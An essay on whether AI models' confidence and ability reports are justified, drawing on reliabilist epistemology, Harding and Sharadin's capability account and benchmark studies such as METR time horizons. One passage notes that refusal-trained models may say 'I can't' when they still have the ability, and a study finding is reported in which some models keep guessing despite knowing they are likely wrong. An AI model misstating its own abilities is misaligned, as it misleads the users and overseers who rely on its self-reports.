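"How confident are you?" may be a poor question to ask a model. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task, from chess problems to reading emotions, and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 in seven ways: their confidence, their ability to do the task, their understanding of it, the effort it required, how pleasant it was, how it related to their self-esteem and how relevant it was to their goals.

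The ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure as well as confidence did, or better. On the harder tasks, the best single rating for each model beat confidence by about 7 AUROC points for commercial models and 9 for open ones. This comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because the best of several, chosen after seeing the results, may have done well partly by chance. But effort repeatedly ranked first, and it also added information when the researchers combined it with confidence. The ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added almost nothing on their own.

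Better ways of asking about confidence closed the gap for some models. When GPT-5.2 mini listed several possible answers with a probability for each, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as its rating of its ability did, with an AUROC of 0.89. For the two open models in this comparison, effort ratings still did this much better than confidence. Effort ratings worked best for problems that need reasoning, while confidence and ability ratings worked better for recalling facts, where a model may produce a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

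One possible explanation is that training has taught models to sound sure of themselves but has given them no similar habit about effort. Consistent with this, effort ratings were less optimistic than stated confidence. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the rating seems to reflect the model as well as the task. However, an effort rating from 1 to 10 isn't a probability, so the researchers had to rescale it before measuring its calibration.

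On the harder tasks, the researchers also asked the questions before the models attempted the task. Models could decline to answer, and in some conditions they first had to consider their confidence, their likely effort, or their confidence, effort and ability together. The table gives the percentage of attempted questions that each model got right.

| Model | Must answer | May decline | Considers confidence | Considers effort | Considers all three |
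|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |

Considering effort helped Claude a lot but barely helped GPT. Considering ability alone made GPT slightly less accurate than letting it decline (43.5%). This matters for ability claims because the question closest to "can you do this?" was useful after an attempt but less reliable before one.

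### Guessing when a fact is not known

Tests that let a model decline often report a guessing rate, which some testers call a hallucination rate. Of the questions that a model doesn't get right, it is the share on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

The guessing rate is the share of the questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining. It doesn't measure calibration, because it ignores stated probabilities, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Suppose two models each get 55 of 100 questions right. The first answers everything, marking 50 answers "90%", of which 45 are right, and 50 answers "20%", of which 10 are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its guessing rate is 100%. The second declines 40 questions and marks its other 60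 answers "100%", though 5 of them are wrong. Its guessing rate is only 5 / 45, or 11%, but it is overconfident by about 8 points. The first model is more useful to people who see the stated probabilities, and the second to people who see only the answers.

A guessing rate measures how willing a model is to answer, much like the acceptance rate in the contract game. Prompts can change it a lot. The results of Bhattacharyya and colleagues imply that Claude's guessing rate fell from about 80% when it was free to decline to about 55% when it also considered effort beforehand, assuming that its answers were otherwise the same as when it had to answer everything. Gemini's rate stayed near 95%, although its ratings before the attempt became more informative when it considered effort and ability. Gemini answered nearly all the questions it would get wrong, even though it had a usable estimate of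 which ones they were.

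## Which class of cases decides whether a report is reliable

Every accuracy figure for a model's confidence reports covers some class of cases, such as Python tasks or trivia questions. A single report belongs to many classes, and the model's reports may be accurate in some and inaccurate in others. Under process reliabilism, justification depends on how often a process gets things right, so reliabilists have to specify which class counts. Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem.

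Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate the problem with Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple nearby. The events in her eyes and brain that led to this belief belong to countless types, each with its own success rate. The same events are a case of forming a belief by sight, of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a window pane. Judging by leaf shape is very reliable, but identifying trees behind solid obstructions usually isn't.

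### One "90%" in several classes

Suppose the coding model writes "90% sure" about a repair to a Python program that uses a rarely used library (a package of ready-made code). The developer has a log of 1,000 earlier repairs that the model also marked "90% sure". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Class of "90%" reports | Reports | Repairs that worked | Success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
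| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | ±2 points |
| About Python | 200 | 150 | 75% | ±6 points |
| About Python with the rare library | 10 | 4 | 40% | ±31 points |

The same new report, produced by the same process, is exactly right when judged by all the model's "90%" reports and 15 points too high when judged by those about Python. It is 50 points too high when judged by those about the rare library, which would mean that the repair will probably fail.

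Classes can also overlap without one containing the other. If the repair is a one-line change, and 96% of the "90%" reports about one-line changes came true, then 90% is slightly too low for that class. Neither one-line changes nor repairs involving the rare library is the narrowest class, because repairs that fit both descriptions form a narrower one. But that class may contain only one earlier repair.

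The margins of error show why very narrow classes are hard to measure. For n cases with success rate p, the margin is roughly

2 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. The narrowest class contains only the present repair, so its success rate will be either 0 or 100%. Kampa explains in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* that a solution has to avoid both this extreme and the opposite one, a class so broad that careful and careless judgements get the same rating.

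The developer doesn't need to pick one class to decide how closely to check the patch. She can start from the Python rate and let the ten cases pull it down, for example by adding ten imaginary repairs that succeed at the Python rate:

(4 + 0.75 × 10) / (10 + 10) = 57.5%.

As her log grows, the imaginary repairs matter less. The method gives her a sensible estimate, but it doesn't show whether the model's report was justified, because the reliability of the model's process can't depend on how many repairs she has logged.

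A process can also have a success rate even if no cases of it have been recorded. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, gives the example of a coin that someone flips once and then destroys. Its only flip came up heads, but that doesn't make it biased. Reliability depends on how the process would do over many runs, and researchers can often test this by running a model again, as Suvarna and colleagues did when they ran each task 32 times.

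### What a solution has to do

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. First, it must be a general rule rather than a series of choices made to fit each case. Choosing case by case would be like explaining who wins horse races by saying that the winner is always "the suitable type" of horse, and deciding which type was suitable after the race. Second, the rule must give believable verdicts about which beliefs are justified. Third, those verdicts must depend on reliability. A theory with two types of process, "based on adequate evidence" and "based on inadequate evidence", might give good verdicts, but it would be a theory about evidence that uses the word "process".

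Mark Heller suggests that context determines the type. If two developers are discussing the rare library and one asks whether the model is reliable, she probably means reliable with that library. Conee and Feldman reply that people who call a belief justified often have no type in mind, or may have the wrong one in mind. In their example, Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a brief glimpse in bad light and calls Smith's belief unjustified, but Smith had recognised the bird's song. Similarly, a developer might assume that the model guessed from the bug description when it had run the tests, but her mistake wouldn't make the model's report any less justified.

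### Typing by algorithm and parameters

Lyons leaves the choice of type to psychology. On his theory, two judgements belong to the same type if they use the same algorithm with the same parameter values. An algorithm is a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. For example, looking up a product in a large table, adding repeatedly, and working digit by digit are three algorithms for multiplication. A parameter is a variable that affects processing according to psychological laws, such as how much attention someone is paying. The type for Smith's judgement is then something like visual recognition of natural objects, at a certain level of attention, image size and contrast. It doesn't include the day of the week, because that isn't a variable in any psychological law. It doesn't specify a maple either, since she would presumably use the same procedure to recognise an oak.

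The algorithm behind a confidence report is the procedure the network carries out to produce the figure. A language model uses the same weights for every token it writes, but that doesn't make everything it does one algorithm, just as a computer's programs don't all use one algorithm because they run on the same circuits. If it did, all the model's confidence reports would belong to one type, along with its poems. When asked how confident it is in a bug fix, a model might list what could go wrong, compare the bug with others it has seen, or write "90%" at once. These are plausibly different algorithms, provided that any steps it writes out actually lead to the figure.

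Lyons decides whether recognising dogs and recognising cats use one algorithm by asking whether damage could remove one ability and leave the other. Researchers can try this on a network by switching off parts of it. If switching off one part left the model unable to estimate its chances on Python bugs but still able to do so on database bugs, that would be evidence of two algorithms. The result may well be less clear, because the same parts of a network can contribute to many abilities. If the Python estimates get much worse and the database estimates get slightly worse, the test doesn't show whether there is one algorithm or two.

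The settings that belong to a model's shape in Sosa's sense, such as its temperature, are good candidates for parameters because each can affect the model's processing across a wide range of prompts. (Lyons notes that some of his parameters fall under Sosa's shape or situation.) The name of the library is not a parameter, since it is only part of what the report is about. The truth of the report isn't one either, because it doesn't affect how the model produces the figure.

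It follows that if the model handles the rare library with the same algorithm and parameter values as popular ones, its "90%" is equally justified for both, even though only 40% of its repairs with the rare library work. Lyons accepts the equivalent result for a birdwatcher who uses one method for every species and is unknowingly much more accurate about some than others. He defends it with the example of a person who "multiplies" numbers by adding them. She gets 2 × 2 right, but that answer is no more justified than her others. By the same reasoning, a generally good method still justifies its results in the cases where it goes wrong.

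He adds that lasting differences in accuracy usually come with differences in parameters. Someone may identify blue jays by seven features and crows by only two. A model may have learned a lot about a popular library and little about a rare one. If the strength of what it retrieves affects its estimates in a regular way, that strength is a parameter, and a report about the rare library belongs with the model's reports about other things it remembers poorly. There may be hundreds of those, so this class would also be easier to measure than one limited to the rare library. The internal signal that Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions might reflect such a parameter, though their experiments weren't designed to establish laws.

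The theory is hard to apply to models mainly because it relies on a science that has already sorted processes into kinds. Psychology has done some of this for people, but researchers have no comparable list of algorithms and laws for language models. The theory also covers only part of the problem, because Lyons treats the choice of environment as a separate question. On his theory, the two identical copies of the coding model use the same type of process, but this doesn't settle whether to measure that process's reliability on familiar projects, at the company where most patches fail, or across both.

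### Typing by evidence

Juan Comesaña identifies the type by what is believed and the evidence the belief is based on. Smith's type is believing that there is a maple nearby on the basis of a certain visual experience. This proposal is attractive partly because many theories of justification already need an account of basing, and reliabilists can use the same account. Bishop (2010) argues that the generality problem affects other theories of justification as well as reliabilism.

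If the model's evidence is the exact text of its prompt, almost every report has its own class. But the model may not respond to all of the text, so a researcher can test which parts affect the report and discover its class instead of choosing one. For example, the researcher can change only the name of the library. If the model's stated confidence stays at 90% whatever the name is, the report probably doesn't depend on the name, and its class includes similar bugs in other libraries.

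Unfortunately, it also favors models that ignore relevant information. The habit model writes the same figure before every job, whatever is in the prompt, so all its reports would belong to one class. If it writes "90%" and 90% of its repairs happen to work, every report would count as justified. Tang's condition about more inclusive grounds avoids this. The prompt includes the rare library's name, and if the model has learned anything that connects this library with failed repairs, the lower success rate counts against its "90%" even though it ignored the name.

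Types that allow only one belief as output cause another problem. Conee and Feldman point out that any such type is perfectly reliable if the belief is a necessary truth, so Nelson, who believes a theorem because of confused reasoning, would again count as justified.

Another objection is that very specific types can leave out how a thinker gets from the evidence to the belief. Suppose Smith and Jones both see a leaf with a pattern of notches that only elms have. Smith knows what elm leaves look like and concludes that the tree is an elm. Jones believes in numerology and has decided that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine and reaches the same conclusion. If the type includes only the sign and the resulting belief, both beliefs count as equally reliable. Two coding models could differ in the same way if both reported 90% confidence based on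 the same error message, but one worked out the fault from it and the other responded only to its length.

Wallbridge (2016), in *Solving the Current Generality Problem*, proposes a more fine-grained account of what a belief is based on. When a model reports its confidence in a bug fix, one could separate its judgement that the fault is a misspelt variable, which is based on the error message, from its expectation that such a fix will pass, which is based on what it has learned about similar repairs. Each part could then have its own track record. This is harder when the report follows a long investigation in which the model weighed dozens of clues from several files. Baker-Hytch, in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argues that for human beliefs reached by complex inference to the best explanation, no type of process gives the right verdict. If he is right,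 reliabilism has most trouble with reports that follow long reasoning.

### Dividing classes by success rate

James Beebe's solution lets statistics pick the class. It begins with processes that solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure on the same kind of system. It then divides this class T by any factor F that changes the chance of a true belief:

P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T).

The relevant type is the broadest class that contains the judgement and can't be divided further by any factor that affects the success rate. In the invented example, the programming language and the library both affect it, while the day of the week presumably doesn't. The relevant type therefore seems to be the class with a 40% success rate, which a worried developer would also choose.

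But the rule then divides the ten repairs with the rare library again, because the four that worked form a class with a success rate of 100% and the six that failed form a class with a rate of 0%. Dutant and Olsson, in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, show that this happens with every type. All true beliefs then come from perfectly reliable processes and all false ones from perfectly unreliable processes. The result is even stranger for confidence reports, because no figure between 0 and 100% could match the success rate of its class.

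Banning classes that mention the outcome doesn't solve the problem. In Smith's case, "near DNA of a certain chemical description" might pick out maples without mentioning them. An exact sequence of characters in a project's files could pick out the successful repairs in the same way.

Kampa allows a type of process to be divided only if the smaller class differs in the problem it solves, the procedure it uses or the kind of system that runs it. Suppose a type covers five judgements that solve the same problem by the same procedure, and three of them are true. The true ones can't form a type of their own, so all five have a reliability of 60%. Conditions such as good light still count because they change the input, which helps determine the problem. If Smith sees a duck in sunshine and Jones sees one in fog, their processes belong to different types.

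Tolly (2019) replies in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* that this proposal either makes types far too narrow or leaves unclear what reliabilism implies, depending on how one reads it. The coding model seems to raise both difficulties. If all its reports answer the same sort of question by the same procedure on the same network, only their inputs can place them in different types. If every difference in input counts, each prompt has its own type.

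Kampa defends very specific types by arguing that different thinkers could, in principle, solve exactly the same problem in exactly the same way. Copies of a language model can do this. But if they choose tokens without randomness, they will all write the same figure and the same patch, so the success rate will be 0 or 100% however many copies there are. If only some differences between inputs matter, the theory needs a rule for choosing which ones, and that was the original problem.

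### Counting only similar cases

Reliabilists can also accept a broad type of process and measure its reliability over only some of its cases. Image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, are one reason to do this. A good classifier is right on more than 90% of its test images, so someone who accepts its answers can plausibly have justified beliefs. But most possible images are meaningless static, and a typical classifier gives a definite answer to those too. It can also fail on realistic pictures. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rotated vehicles into unusual poses and found that a classifier got 97% of the poses wrong, in one case identifying an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Classifiers like this are unreliable when measured over all possible inputs.

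Narrower types of process don't obviously help, because the classifier runs the same program on every image and the person who believes its answers does the same thing each time. Dividing the cases by success rate brings back the collapse that Dutant and Olsson described. The remaining option is to measure reliability over inputs similar to the actual one and answers with similar content. Reliability in that range must also not be accidental.

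For example, Buolamwini and Gebru reported in 2018 that programs which classified faces by gender were about 99% accurate for white men, but that accuracy for another group was as low as about 65%. On the local view, a user could be justified in believing the answer for a white man's face but not for a face from the other group. Reliability can vary with the answer as well as the input, because a classifier may be good at recognising teapots and bad at recognising printers.

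Lyons would object that this separates a bad method's lucky successes from its failures, as with the person who multiplies by adding. A defender can require a fairly large range whose boundary doesn't depend on where the method succeeds. The inputs close to 2 × 2 include 2 × 3, where adding gives the wrong answer. But this doesn't determine how large the range should be.

For confidence reports, similar content could mean other figures of about 90%, which fits Dunn's way of measuring reliability. Similar inputs are harder to define. With images, a researcher can compare pixels or vary the lighting. With text, counting changed words is a poor measure of similarity. "The test server is running" and "the test server is not running" differ by one word, but the repair may be easy in one case and impossible in the other. A French translation of the bug report shares almost no words with the original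 but describes the same bug.

Another method uses a network to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and treats prompts with close numbers as similar. This can capture shared subject matter, but the result depends on the network used. If it is the coding model itself, two bugs count as similar when the model represents them similarly. If its representations don't capture how the rare library differs from popular ones, its mistakes with the rare library would be averaged with its successes with the popular ones.

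Software engineers could instead compare bugs by features such as the language, the library and the number of files involved. That makes more sense for predicting repairs, but someone has to decide which features matter and how much. If the library counts for a lot, the range is close to the ten cases with a 40% success rate, and if it counts for little, the range is close to the 200 cases with a 75% rate. Under the local view, much of the generality problem therefore becomes the problem of defining similarity. The view does rule out judging the report by wildly different inputs, and it gives researchers a test, which is to reword the bug report, change irrelevant details and check whether the figures still match the success rate.

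### Competences have types too

On competence views, the coding model's report is justified if it comes from an ability to estimate its own chances. This could be the ability to estimate its chances on repairs in general, on Python repairs, or on repairs with this library. In the invented example, the model might have the first ability and lack the last. Conee and Feldman raise the same question about mechanisms. When someone makes a judgement using only black-and-white vision, the mechanism could be her whole visual system, the part sensitive to black and white, or only the portion of that part active at the time.

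Sosa suggests that the relevant types are those about which the thinker's community can usefully generalise. Conee and Feldman reply that this needn't select a single type, since several may be useful. For AI systems, the community is also hard to identify. A company that uses the rare library every day needs to know how well the model handles it, while most other users will never need to know.

A competence also needs suitable conditions. The model's poor estimates for the rare library count against its competence if that library is an ordinary part of the job, but not if it is exceptional, as a hurricane is for a driver. Training data are an unreliable guide to which conditions are normal because they may leave out common situations, as they did with many faces. Designers' intentions are no more reliable, since designers can expect too much of a system or be surprised by what it can do.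 Conditions also change. Programs that forecast demand for products were accurate until the pandemic changed what people bought.

The "90%" about the rare library is a competent estimate under some descriptions of the model's skill but not others. A competence theorist can fairly say that the driver's skill is real whichever conditions people care about, but that reply works only if it is already clear which skill she has.

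## What it is for a model to have an ability

Whether a model is justified in claiming "I can add two-digit numbers" depends on what would make the claim true. A single right or wrong sum isn't enough to show whether the model has this ability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose an account of what it takes to have an ability, designed for language models.

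### Succeeding and trying

Harding and Sharadin think most researchers assume that a model can do something if there are some conditions in which it reliably does it. They object that a model can reliably get the right results while doing something else. In their example, Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries almost perfectly. But if he is only separating worn vases from well-kept ones, and the worn ones all happen to be forgeries, he can't detect forgeries. The language model BERT similarly scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but in 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that its scores came largely from shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. It did much worse on examples where the shortcuts failed.

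To exclude such coincidences, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Their version for models is roughly this:

A model can do X if and only if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever X is the aim that best explains its output.

They describe a model that meets the "best explains" condition as trying, but they don't assume that it wants or intends anything. An aim explains an output if it helps to predict how the output would change in other circumstances. Their test is whether the output changes when the question is altered in ways that matter to X, and stays the same when it is altered in other ways.

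Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If it is adding, it should give a different answer when the user changes 23 to 24, and the same answer when she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If she first tells the model to answer 57 whatever she asks, changing 23 to 24 makes no difference, so it isn't trying to add. Suppose she instead tells it to pick a random number between 50 and 60, and it picks 57. Writing "plus" instead of the plus sign will probably change the answer, so it isn't trying to add then either.

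A model can also try to do a task and fail. For example, a model that adds without ever carrying would answer 52 for 27 + 35 and 53 for 28 + 35, however the user worded the question. Both answers are wrong, but addition without carrying explains them well.

The test deals less well with random mistakes. Suppose a model gets 70% of sums right and makes random errors on the rest. Rewording a question it got wrong will usually change its answer, so the test wouldn't count the wrong answer as an attempt at addition. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that aren't attempts before counting successes. With one rewording per sum, it would keep about 70% of the right answers and almost none of the wrong ones, and the model would look nearly perfect. They do say, though, that their test is only one way to make "best explains" precise, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.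 Researchers could also judge the answers together, since addition with occasional errors explains the whole set better than random output does.

Leaving coincidental successes aside, the analysis divides a model's success rate in two:

P(success) = P(tries) × P(success, given that it tries).

Harding and Sharadin use this division to interpret common methods. Putting worked examples in a prompt can get a model to try the intended task, while telling it to reason step by step raises its chance of success when it tries. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers how often it tries. A model that replies "I can't write that" after such training may therefore still have the ability, in which case its reply would be false if read literally as a claim about ability.

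The analysis has a problem if the training works perfectly, so that no prompt gets the model to try. The model may still be such that it would succeed if it tried, but it seems more natural to say that the training has removed the ability. A similar problem arises for a person who dances well except when she tries to, because nerves then make her flail. One amendment is to require that some action be open to her, such as moving to the music, that would result in her dancing if she tried it. For a text model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how open an action is by the probability that the model produces text that counts as doing it.

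### Which system "I" refers to

When an AI system says "I can add two-digit numbers", "I" might refer to the neural network alone or to the network together with other software. The network only scores possible next tokens. Other programs prepare its input and pick the tokens, and a company may add hidden instructions, content filters and tools such as a calculator. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the network and treat everything else as conditions in which it runs. They regard this choice as largely a convention, guided by the principle that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model might as well count as part of it.

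Oddly, the convention seems to imply that any network that can copy two numbers into a calculator can add. If the calculator is only a condition, the network reliably gives the sum when that condition is met. Its answers also change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it passes the test for trying. It would be better to say that the network can use a calculator and that the two together can add. Harding and Sharadin's principle allows this if the calculator is always attached, and they accept that adding enough software creates a new model.

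To a user, the "I" in an AI product's output most naturally means the whole product. A coding model can't open a file without tools, so its claim that it can fix a bug has to be about the network and its tools together. A model that learned to write "I can run code" in a product with a tool for running code may repeat the claim in a product without one, where it is false.

A filter that blocks every harmful output prevents the product from producing any, but Harding and Sharadin say that the network keeps its general ability and the filter only masks it. They also separate what a model can do from what people can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that could not create it alone.

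### Which test stands for the ability

A test needs a set of questions and a rule for what counts as success. For addition, the questions could be all the pairs of whole numbers from 10 to 99. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 of these, counting 23 + 34 and 34 + 23 separately, and an answer succeeds if it equals the sum. But a tester could instead use word problems or photographs of handwritten sums, and could accept or reject "fifty-seven" as an answer to 23 + 34. Such choices can greatly affect the result. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at coding after an update, when it had only changed how it formatted its code.

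A model might also pass by memorising answers. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a model that had memorised all 8,100 sums could add two-digit numbers, but one that had memorised only the 200 sums in a published test could not, even if it got a perfect score. Testing it on other sums would reveal this. If its job only ever involved those 200 sums, however, it would have a narrower ability that was good enough for the job.

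In their view, no standard test can define an ability, because many abilities, such as organising one particular person's calendar, have no such test. Where tests exist, their makers' choices affect what the scores mean. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how often leading models fail at things people find easy, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They built *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions from Google, from seed questions, and kept a seed only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd. A score on the exam therefore can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, follows the principle that researchers should establish that questions are easy for people without regard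 to how models do on them. Failures then show gaps in what models can do, though not the causes of those gaps.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their capabilities in this work are getting harder to measure. Some of the tasks in the update call for judgement. METR's staff didn't find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot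 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for the physical task of making coffee is about two minutes. The claim "I can do work that takes a person several hours" may therefore be true of programming and little else.

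### Which conditions count

A model might add correctly when the user writes "What is 23 + 34?" but fail when the same sum comes at the end of a long conversation. Its success can also depend on the temperature, the time allowed for reasoning and any examples in the prompt. Sosa would assign some of these conditions to a competence's shape and others to its situation. Harding and Sharadin require only that the model reliably succeed in some conditions when it tries, so it can have an ability even if it fails in others, just as a person who can recognise forgeries keeps that ability in a badly lit room.

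This makes "I can't" much harder to establish than "I can". Success under one good set of conditions is enough to support "I can", but "I can't" is true only if no set would work, and nobody can try them all. A model that failed to add under one prompt might succeed under another. Another way to check is to retrain the model slightly. If that produces the ability, Harding and Sharadin count it as indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

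Choosing a prompt that contains the answer would be cheating. The requirement that the model be trying rules this out, since a model that only copies "57" from the prompt would still copy it if the numbers changed. With such prompts excluded, Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under whichever conditions suit each one best. Using the same prompt for all of them can handicap one model more than another, even though it may look fairer.

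*Measured or Real?* (2026) shows how much the conditions can matter even on easy material. It tested 15 models on 2,365 multiple-choice questions in 32 configurations, which differed in their wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It also measured how consistently a single configuration identifies the questions that are hard for a model, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfectly consistent). No model scored above 0.65, but averaging over all 32 configurations gave at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. A model that fails a question in one configuration may therefore answer it correctly in another, and even accurate models can be unstable in this way.

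A user rarely knows the best prompt, so it may not help her that one exists. The conditions that matter for a claim made to her are the ones she is likely to create, including her own wording. Harding and Sharadin allow claims to be restricted in this way. In a web application, for example, the company fixes most of the conditions and only the prompt varies.

### How often is "reliably"

Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* into families of four close variants. They tested 18 models on single questions, without tools. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. They scored 100% on the most generous measure, which gives credit for succeeding at least once in several tries. So on one reading of "can", these models can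 handle every family in the exam, and on another they can't handle about one in seven. (Models have been improving at it. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress over the previous six months.)

How much repetition lowers a model's score depends on whether its errors are independent. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time. Suppose instead that one model always misses the same 243 of the 8,100 two-digit sums and never misses the others, while another has a 3% chance of missing any sum on each try. Both are right 97% of the time on single tries. If each sum is tried four times, the first model gets all four tries right on 97% of the sums, and the second does so on about 89%. A user who knows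 which sums the first model misses can also work around them.

Repeated runs can reveal differences between models that don't show up in a single run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had overlapping margins of error. Over repeated runs, however, Astra solved all 25 problems in a set every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three of its runs.

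METR's time horizon uses a much lower standard of success, 50%. METR fits each model's results with a curve that has two parameters. It has roughly this form, where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

When a task's length t equals the model's horizon h, the probability of success is one half. If β is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a model with a 24-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on six-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The claim "I can do tasks that take a person a day" might therefore be true if the standard is 50% success but badly misleading if it is 99%.

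The 15-minute figure would also be an unreliable measurement. METR explains that 99% time horizons can't be estimated without much larger and better sets of tasks, with about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. Even a model that failed only 1% of the time would have just a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults, because if 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The two-parameter curve also causes problems at lower standards. For example, a model that gets better at the tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter estimated 80% horizon.

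No single standard suits every ability. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to spot. But someone checking whether a model can produce hate speech may worry about even one success.

### What one system's scores leave open

People often want to use a claim about a model's ability to predict how it will do on untested tasks. Even a long record of scores may not be enough for this. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare the problem to high jumping. If an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts is much less useful for prediction unless we also know how high the bars were.

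To find out how high the bars were for AI systems, Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate what each of about 19,500 test questions demands, on a scale from 0 to 5, for abilities such as factual memory and planning. They grouped these into eight broader abilities. A simple version of their statistical model is

P(success on question j) = σ(α + the average of (c_k − d_jk)).

Here c_k is the system's level on ability k, d_jk is how much of that ability question j requires, and the average covers the abilities the question requires. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The baseline α raises or lowers the probability of success on all questions.

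Suppose a system has levels of 3 and 1 on two abilities, a question demands 2 of each, and α is 0. The differences are 1 and −1, which average 0, so the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its levels are 4 and 2 and α is −1, the chance is still 50%, and the two descriptions give matching chances on every other question too. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether a strong system took a harsh test or a weaker one a gentler test, although with enough varied questions we can tell that the first ability is two levels above the second.

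Prunty and colleagues checked this with 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had set themselves. When they estimated a separate baseline for each system, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for the shape of the profile, meaning each system's relative strengths and weaknesses, but only 0.12 for its overall level. When all the systems shared one baseline, the correlation for level rose to 0.98 and the correlation for shape didn't change. They point out that they used the same assumptions to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the check doesn't show that real systems fit those assumptions.

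A shared baseline adds the assumption that the test is equally harsh on every system. If one system loses marks because it formats its answers in an unexpected way, the method will treat this as low ability. The assumption is also hard to combine with Harding and Sharadin's advice to test each model in the conditions that suit it best, unless the test is equally harsh on all the models under those conditions.

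How to combine abilities is also an open question. If they are averaged, strength in one makes up for weakness in another. That seems wrong for a task like adding numbers shown in a photograph, since a system that can't read the digits will fail however well it adds. Prunty and colleagues therefore used a formula that gives extra weight to the weakest ability a question needs, and chose the amount of extra weight that worked best in their simulations.

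They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall level, but all six had similar shapes. They were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects. (The scale for each ability is separate, so level 4 in memory isn't necessarily equal to level 4 in planning, and comparisons between abilities depend partly on how the researchers wrote the scales.)

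This affects claims like "my arithmetic is good enough for your accounts", which compares a general level of ability with the demands of a new task. It doesn't affect "I can add two-digit numbers" if that means only success on the 8,100 sums, because a tester can count the correct answers. A model's own results could support its claim to be better at arithmetic than at planning, at least on the scales used, without supporting any claim about how good it is at either.

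### Precise enough for the purpose

People manage well with vague ability claims. Someone who says "I can swim" doesn't specify how far or in what kind of water, but her friends can usually tell what she means. Perhaps a model's claims need only be precise enough for how people use them. Even with two options for each of the four choices, "I can add two-digit numbers" has sixteen readings. But if a model gets almost every sum right, with or without a calculator and however people ask, all sixteen are true and nobody needs to choose between them.

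Rough measurements can also be good enough for some purposes. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the margin of error ran from under two hours to over twenty. That range is too wide to rank the model against similar ones, but it is less of a problem for measuring progress over several years, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude. Prunty and colleagues offer their profiles for the similarly modest purpose of choosing which uses of AI are worth trying out.

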